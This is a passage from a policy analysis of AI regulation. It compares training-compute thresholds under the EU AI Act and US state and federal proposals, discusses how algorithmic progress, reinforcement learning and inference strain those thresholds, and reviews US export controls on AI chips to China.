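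AI safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak on models above the threshold. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the bill would override most state laws on frontier AI. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill's compute threshold is ten times lower. Cimino has promised to revise the wording on state laws and said that it is probably time to re-evaluate the levels of harm, which came from California law.

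### One developer, two models

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, all of it from AI, sells its models in the EU and in all three states. It trains one model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and later trains another, its first to use as much as 2 × 10^26. At the same rental prices, the compute costs about $104 million for the first model and $414 million for the second.

| Law or proposal | At 5 × 10^25 FLOP | At 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
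|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | The same |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Nothing | Similar transparency duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
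| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | Nothing | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model; undergo yearly audits |
| Anthropic's framework, if it becomes law | Publish a safety framework and regular risk reports; hire an independent evaluator | The same |
| Executive Order 14110, before its revocation | Nothing | Notify the government; share test results and security measures |

The first model is at five times the European threshold and half the American one. A company that sells it in Europe already has to do most of the safety work, so crossing 10^26 mainly adds American paperwork and, in Illinois, an auditor. A company that sells only in the United States has no duties under these laws until it crosses 10^26, when several sets of them apply.

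The company can also cross 10^26 without starting a new model. If it gives the first model another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and California counts all of it. SB 1047 would not have covered the first model at its original 5 × 10^25 FLOP if the company had trained it from scratch. But the bill would have applied if the company had used that compute to fine-tune another developer's covered model.

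A smaller company would have far fewer duties in the United States. If the developer of the larger model had $300 million in revenue, it would still have to publish basic information and report serious incidents in California, but it wouldn't be subject to the full safety framework, New York's duties or the Illinois audits. Anthropic's framework wouldn't cover it either, unless the company spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Its EU duties as the developer of a systemic-risk model wouldn't change, because Article 51 has no revenue test.

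The penalties differ even more than the duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum is $60 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about 0.25 per cent of what the company spent on compute for the larger model.

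## Keeping a threshold accurate as AI changes

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Training runs keep getting bigger, so the threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so models that once would have required more compute than the threshold start to appear below it. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the capable ones.

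### Too many models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each training-compute threshold. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, divided it among large and small models in much the same proportions as in the past, and counted the models above each threshold. For the end of 2028, their central estimate is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90 per cent chance of between 103 and 306, and 81 above 10^26, with a 90 per cent chance of between 45 and 148. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before. The main weakness is the assumption that the proportions will stay much the same. If only a few companies can afford to keep up, total compute could grow just as fast with far fewer models.

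The forecast looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, so the count would have to grow by about 60 per cent a year to reach 165, which is much slower than the growth of training compute. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. That might put the count slightly ahead of the forecast, though "tens" is too vague to be sure. Counts above 10^26 are less certain because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. If Sacks is right that the leading models take about 10^27, the largest laboratories passed 10^26 some time ago, but it is unclear how many smaller companies have done so.

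Other forecasts are much less precise. Erben and colleagues forecast between 25 and 2,007 models above 10^25 for the year from August 2025. Each assessment takes expert time, and this range is too wide to help an agency decide how many people to hire. They would rather have the regulator study the 10 to 20 most advanced models properly, and they advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

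But a model that is ordinary compared with the frontier can still be harmful. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will match one that would have taken 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods. When the EU chose its threshold, nobody had trained a model with close to that much compute. Some of the 165 models will be old ones that no longer worry anyone, but others will be new and far more capable than the models the EU had in mind.

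### Capable models below the threshold

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a lot. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, put the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance at roughly two- to sixfold. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that it halves about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Threefold is therefore a fair working figure. After three years, what once took 10^26 FLOP would take

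10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is below the EU and American thresholds. At the H100 rents of late 2026, the cost would fall from $207 million to about $8 million, but this result depends heavily on the rate.

| Years later | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
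| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The range is hard to narrow because researchers would have to train very large models several times with different methods to measure efficiency at the frontier, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a smooth yearly rate may be accurate over a decade but not over the next six months.

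To keep a threshold catching models with today's abilities, a regulator has to divide it by about three every year. To catch only models near the frontier, the regulator has to multiply it by about four every year, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows that fast. After three years, the two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of 27 × 64, or about 1,700. More careful measurement can't settle which one to use, so the regulator has to decide what the threshold is for.

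Erben and colleagues would have the threshold track the frontier. They see it as a way to learn what is coming, and would lower it only as a last resort, since a lower number would cover many older models. Once an ability becomes cheap, they want other rules to deal with it and, like Sastry and colleagues, they count on society to have built defences by then. This seems right for risks such as phishing, where defences can improve quickly, but it is much less reassuring for biological weapons, because a two-year head start leaves little time to develop a vaccine and build the factories to make it.

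### Hooker's case and the reply

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known attack on thresholds. It concludes that current ones are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes a similar case to policymakers. Cohere has an interest in the outcome of this debate, but the arguments still deserve an answer.

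Hooker's first objection is that no government had justified the number it chose. Models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP already produce toxic text and memorise private data, though larger models do so more. The American threshold was above every model then in use, so it relied on a prediction that some new danger would appear at a larger scale. Hooker thinks researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. If they can't predict that, they can't know where to set the threshold.

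The other main argument is that size has become a bad guide to performance. On a public leaderboard of open models, Hooker found that more and more large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The 180-billion-parameter Falcon does much worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Cleaner data and better training methods explain much of this, and neither adds to the count of operations.

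These comparisons weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because they compare models by parameters rather than compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 7.2 × 10^23, so Falcon has 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. The small Llama still outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, so training compute alone is not a reliable measure of ability.

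Defenders of thresholds mostly want to use them as a filter, which only has to rank models well enough that testing the highest-ranked ones is a good use of the regulator's time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat large ones, but points out that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that it should never determine whether a developer may go ahead with something dangerous.

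After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they reached much the same view. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise against using training compute alone and think it may work best as a first screen that takes little effort. Bommasani had questioned compute as a measure since 2023, and the concession is grudging, prefaced with "if training compute thresholds are used at all".

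The reply works well for models of about the same age but badly across years. Two laboratories training in the same year know many of the same techniques, so the one that uses ten times as much compute will usually get the stronger model. Falcon came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, and that one year was enough to reverse the order their compute would predict. Hooker is therefore right about fixed thresholds, and the defenders are right that compute can still pick out the leading models of the moment. They disagree less than it appears from the titles, since Hooker also recommends a threshold, but one that changes over time.

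### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Compute was easiest to interpret when nearly all of it went into pre-training, where scaling laws describe what each extra operation buys. Erben and colleagues think the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened since then. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, is a good illustration. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

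6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Later training brought the total to about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the EU's threshold. Yet DeepSeek's report on R1 describes an experimental version that received only reinforcement learning after pre-training. This raised its score on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, close to that of an early version of OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models.

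Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, at least where the law includes later training. But it changes how total compute relates to capability, because a small amount of well-aimed training can add a great deal of ability in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Erben and colleagues describe how thresholds could fail altogether if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving old ones with later training that uses little compute. Capability would then rise with little increase in compute, and lowering the threshold would only overwhelm the regulator with weak models. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, since developers were still scaling up.

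Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train several small open models. One of them, with 7 billion parameters and less than 10^24 FLOP of training compute, solved 55.5 per cent of the same contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent, although it probably took more than ten times as much compute to train. GPT-4o was much better at most other things, but the result shows that a model trained with relatively little compute can still be strong at a single skill. That is a problem for a regulator worried about one particular dangerous skill.

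Inference compute is a bigger problem because no training count includes it. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

When a user pays for 20 answers instead of one, the model's training compute stays the same. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the emerging British rules and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. Such a model could fall far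 below a threshold. Software that gives a model tools and memory also adds ability without any further training.

Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. It could still be a decent guide to capability, however. Inference also has limits. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe accuracy rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, so if one tenfold increase adds five points, the next five points require another tenfold increase. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* adds that gains level off unless researchers work out how to use the extra compute, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Anyone who relies on inference also has to pay for that compute again with every use.

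Counting inference compute toward the threshold would make the total depend on the user as well as the model. The same model could be below the threshold when a student asks it for a recipe and above it when a company runs it for a week on one problem. The developer couldn't know the total in advance, and the regulator would have to monitor how people use the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests adding a second, lower training threshold for some systems instead. That would be easier to enforce, but it would also cover many of the ordinary models that a higher threshold is meant to exclude.

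### Revising the number

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold regularly. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments to consider. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because more companies can then cross it. The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" probably supports raising the threshold, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which keep getting larger.

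The Commission can do this by a delegated act, a type of secondary law that it drafts itself, without reopening the AI Act. It has been slow to use the power. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about catastrophic risks, also supported a revision. That same year, Erben and colleagues published their advice to move the threshold to 10^26.

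In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Work on the other criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority, which is unfortunate, because those criteria would help most with capable models below the threshold. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but it did not change the compute threshold. When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the threshold was still the one negotiators had chosen in 2023.

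An agency has reasonable grounds to hesitate before changing a threshold. Companies plan training runs months ahead, and a run can take up to six months, so a sudden change could catch a developer halfway through. Raising the threshold would also free some companies from duties they had just spent money to meet. But the power to revise a threshold does little good if the agency doesn't use it, and the delay weakens the argument that a fixed number is acceptable because it can always be updated.

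Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year. With training compute growing four- to fivefold annually, each review would have to allow for about a twofold increase before the next one. They would publish the threshold's likely future range so that developers could plan, and keep an emergency procedure for breakthroughs. They lean towards giving the job to a permanent expert body, which would build up knowledge that an occasional committee lacks. This arrangement costs more and gives companies less certainty. Under any schedule, a developer can also time a run to finish before a change, or reveal information about its models only when that would move the threshold in its favour.

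### Thresholds that move by themselves

A legislature could avoid the delay by writing a formula into the law. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady and manageable number. If the largest run in late 2026 uses about 10^27 FLOP, the formula would set the threshold at about 10^26 FLOP, which is already a threshold in American law.

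The formula keeps the threshold from covering too many models, but over time it makes the problem of missed models worse. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold will reach 1.6 × 10^27 by late 2028. By then, on the threefold estimate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 in 2026 with only 1.1 × 10^25, about 1/145 of the threshold. A model that needed testing in 2026 would not need it two years later, even if nothing had made it safer.

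It also depends on the size of the largest training run, which companies keep secret. The regulator would have to know this figure wherever the run took place, and smaller developers would need it to tell whether the law applied to them. One company could change everyone's duties by announcing a record run or by keeping quiet about one.

Hooker's version would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. This depends less on any single company, but it requires agreement on what counts as a model. People upload huge numbers of slightly modified open models. If all of them counted, the top 1 per cent could include hundreds of models, and an increase in small uploads would lower the threshold even if frontier models had not changed. Hooker would also combine several measures of performance in a risk index rather than rely on compute alone, but this would introduce the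 problems of testing.

### Testing what models can do

Capability tests are a much more direct measure of a model's danger than training compute is. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a method for measuring capability under the AI Act. It combines a model's scores on a varied set of existing tests into a simple measure of general ability, using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few underlying patterns behind many related scores. A regulator could then compare each new model with the most advanced ones. An efficient or distilled model's score would reflect its ability even if its training used little compute.

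Such tests still come too late to replace compute as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules about training data, which a developer would struggle to follow if it learned only after training that they applied.

When a test decides whether the law applies to a developer, the developer has a reason to test gently. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered, and very few decided that they were. Outside testers would help, but they would need access to the model and agreement on which tests to trust. A model with a middling score for general ability could also still be dangerous if it were unusually good at virology.

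Another possible criterion is the number of users, which the AI Act already allows the Commission to consider. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* recommends ways to measure it when assessing risks that grow with use, such as the effects of a biased model on which many people rely. The criterion would help little with a model that a single person could misuse to design a pathogen.

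### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI has suggested a measure somewhere between compute and a capability test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI laboratories on 30 November 2026 to agree on limits to how far their models exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past one. Altman and Brockman proposed using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

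Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

If the model gives the right token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were picking at random from eight options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers already track almost the same quantity during pre-training, the prediction error that scaling laws describe.

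A limit on perplexity is attractive because it accounts for better algorithms. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions from a third of the compute, training compute falls but perplexity doesn't change, so the limit wouldn't become outdated the way a limit on FLOP does. Heim and Koessler had seen promise in a related idea, "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. Perplexity would let a regulator measure the result directly instead of estimating the adjustment.

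Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic published its models' figures and offered to work with others on the question. But Kaplan argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them to use more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is probably the strongest. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at a task without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, as the R1 experiment suggests. A laboratory that had reached its perplexity limit could leave its base model alone and put all its new compute into reinforcement learning, and its models would keep getting more capable without changing the official number. Perplexity corrects for better pre-training, an older weakness of compute thresholds,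 but misses the newer ones: reinforcement learning, tools and inference. This is more serious because OpenAI wants the measure to help decide when a laboratory may go further, not just which models to test.

The score would also be easy to game. It depends on which text the testers choose and how the model divides it into tokens. A developer could also make a model slightly worse at predicting text without harming its useful skills. Secret test passages and a fixed unit of text, such as the byte, would help with accidental errors but not deliberate ones.

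### Rules for companies instead of models

Because it is hard to say which models matter, the law could apply to companies instead. A covered company would answer for all its work, including models it uses only internally, and nobody would have to decide whether a distilled or retrained model was a new one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, because risk comes from its hardware and decisions as well as its models, and a model can do harm without being released. The paper counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. This definition stays current as AI improves without counting operations, though somebody still has to judge what a year behind means.

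The hard part is choosing which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues warn against using ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek was a small company when it produced R1, and OpenAI and Anthropic have few employees compared with most large corporations. A threshold based on headcount could therefore miss the companies that matter and include large ones that do little AI development, such as a carmaker testing a chatbot. Spending on AI research, which the Carnegie Endowment favours and Anthropic's framework partly adopts, is a much better measure. Accountants can check it every year, and it includes experiments and reinforcement learning that a measure of the compute used in one training run can miss.

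A spending threshold can also miss capable models built cheaply from existing ones. Once a large company has released the weights of a capable model, or sold access to its answers, a small company can distil or retrain it for a tiny fraction of the original cost and stay outside the law's scope. Compute thresholds have a similar problem, because more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The European Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is only a partial answer, because officials first have to notice the model, and a small developer with no duty to report has little reason to draw their attention to it.

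## Deciding which chips may be exported, and to whom

A training-compute threshold applies only to developers that a government can regulate. The United States can't make a laboratory in China publish a safety framework, but it can restrict which chips the laboratory buys, since American companies design nearly all of the best ones. It has to decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely and which buyers may have them anyway. It has revised both decisions repeatedly since 2022, sometimes reversing itself within months.

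### How an export licence works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number. AI chips come under 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Before shipping a chip, the seller checks its classification, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, because whether the sale needs a licence can depend on all four. If it does, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other government departments.

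Each rule also sets the standard officials use to review licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant has an exceptional case. Case-by-case review falls between the two and gives officials much more discretion. Licence exceptions let a seller ship without applying if the sale meets certain conditions.

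BIS sorts countries into groups and treats group D:5 most strictly. This group contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since November 2023, the chip rules have also depended on where a buyer is headquartered. In December 2026, for example, a German company can buy a server full of H100s without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company also needs one, and BIS reviews its application with a presumption of denial. The restrictions still apply after the sale, so the first buyer may need a licence to pass the chips on.

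### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak tera-operations per second × bit length of the operation.

A tera-operation is a trillion operations. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

In 16-bit arithmetic it performs half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long, and 989 × 16 gives the same result. Multiplying by the bit length means that a designer can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. If the precisions give different results, the highest one counts. (The doubled 16-bit speed in Nvidia's specification happens to be the same number, but TPP ignores that doubling.)

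Anyone with a data sheet can work out a chip's TPP. But TPP doesn't measure how fast the chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia has taken advantage of both omissions.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The stated aim of the October 2022 controls was to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons and high-tech surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that it had also tried not to interfere unduly with ordinary trade, so it restricted only chips with both a speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The connection limit made sense because a chip with a slow connection is harder to use in a large cluster.

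Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of about 5,000 and a 600 GB/s connection, reached both limits. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had a 400 GB/s connection. It also slowed the H100's connection to make the H800, which was legal to export even though it had over three times the rule's TPP limit. Engineers can make up for much of the lost connection speed by arranging a training run so that the chips exchange less data.

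In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own. To stop buyers from simply using many smaller chips, it added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now fell under the strictest control if its density reached 5.92. BIS also created a lower category for weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a die of 814 square millimetres:

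2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

It therefore stayed out of both categories. It was weak for training, with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it could read its memory faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with the H100's 3,350. That made it well suited to inference, where memory speed often matters more.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to make it harder for Chinese companies to buy chips through them. BIS would presume approval for most buyers there. The same rule introduced the licence requirement based on where a company is headquartered.

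BIS had received 43 sets of relevant comments on the 2022 controls. Some companies complained that only a few specialists could understand the rules, so cautious firms would stop selling products that were still legal. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the business American companies lost. Several commenters wanted BIS to consult industry before issuing rules or to delay their start. BIS simplified the definition of a controlled chip but rejected a long delay, because Chinese buyers would have used six months' notice to stockpile. The rush to buy high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls suggests BIS was right about stockpiling.

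### The AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 rule replaced a list of suspect countries with a worldwide system that put countries in three tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving trustworthy buyers access to large clusters.

| Tier | Countries | Access to AI chips |
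|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted for companies based there |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Singapore, Poland and Israel | A national limit, with more for approved data-centre companies |
| 3 | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The national limit for a tier 2 country was a total TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the TPP of an H100 turns this into a number of chips:

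790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year would not have counted towards the limit. The limit would have kept the largest clusters in the United States and its closest allies, but 50,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can still perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

The best argument for the rule was that chips can reach China through any country that doesn't control them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists the measures that applied that idea worldwide: a global licence requirement, three new licence exceptions, changes to two existing ones, new authorisations for data centres and the control on model weights. Nvidia strongly opposed the rule, and governments friendly to the United States resented limits on their purchases. Critics also feared that tier 2 countries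 would turn to Chinese suppliers, though Huawei, which couldn't meet demand at home, could hardly have supplied many of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters couldn't be sure which older rules still applied. For example, they were unsure about the license requirement for companies headquartered in China until 31 May 2026, when BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it had applied since 2023, wherever the company was located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the confusion to the rule's rollback. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters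 report, the long delay in replacing the rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used. A narrower rule that BIS enforced from the start would probably have stopped more of these chips.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which total processing performance (TPP) doesn't measure. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and it later asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales had to resume so that China would resume its rare earth exports, a trade reason unrelated to whether the chip is dangerous.

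Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said US officials might respond by offering better chips, to keep customers away from Huawei. President Trump had already suggested selling a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 per cent less performance. The institute calculated that even that chip would have roughly 12 to 17 times the computing power of an H20.

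Trump instead settled on the H200, an H100 with faster memory and the same TPP of 15,800. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, and that AMD could sell its similar MI325X on the same terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

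| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | Free until late 2023, then presumption of denial |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 GB/s | Free until April 2025; licences promised from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Presumption of denial, then case by case since January 2026 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial, then case by case since January 2026 |
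| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

BIS evidently started from the chips it wanted to allow and set the limits just above them. To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller has to certify that:

- the sale won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that their chips need;
- its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
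- the Chinese buyer keeps the chips physically secure and screens anyone who uses them remotely;
- the buyer won't put them to a prohibited military use;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.

The rule covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan. Nvidia therefore has to import them before it can export them, and a proclamation issued at the same time put a 25 per cent tariff on those imports. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the tariff exempts nearly all domestic uses, so in practice it falls on chips bound for China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government requires the chips to enter the country and taxes them as imports.

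BIS presented the policy as a way to preserve American leadership in AI, with conditions to ensure that China's computing capacity didn't overtake America's. The main commercial argument was that sales to China would take business from Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, opposed the decision on the grounds that Huawei couldn't catch up with Nvidia anyway. The production estimates support this argument, because if Huawei can make less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, American chips sold to China mostly add to the supply from Huawei instead of replacing it.

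Members of Congress objected too. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, warned that a worldwide shortage of memory might make the supply conditions hard to meet. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require notice to Congress 30 days before BIS approves such a sale. His committee passed it in January.

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Mast objected that some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War lists as Chinese military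 companies, and that Nvidia had proposed to sell through possible smuggling fronts. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips each, and for four buyers, including subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, to buy 75,000 AMD chips each. If all 879,000 chips were H200s or MI325Xs, they would provide at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire production for 2026.

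But the records, which date from May, are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). One reason was that Beijing had begun requiring its own import licenses for the chips. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was admitting a limited number and requiring each company to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland.

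Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if the quarter's sales had included all 600,000, each would have cost only $4,000, while Epoch AI puts the price of the newer B300 at roughly $40,000. Either Nvidia sold most of them at other times or the count is too high.

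For most of 2026, the Chinese government limited H200 imports more tightly than the US government did. That suited Americans who wanted China to have less compute, but it defeated the plan to win back Huawei's customers.

### Licences for five more countries

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a licence requirement, effective three days later, for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick found these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on to others. The same rule also controls the renting of chips to Chinese companies.

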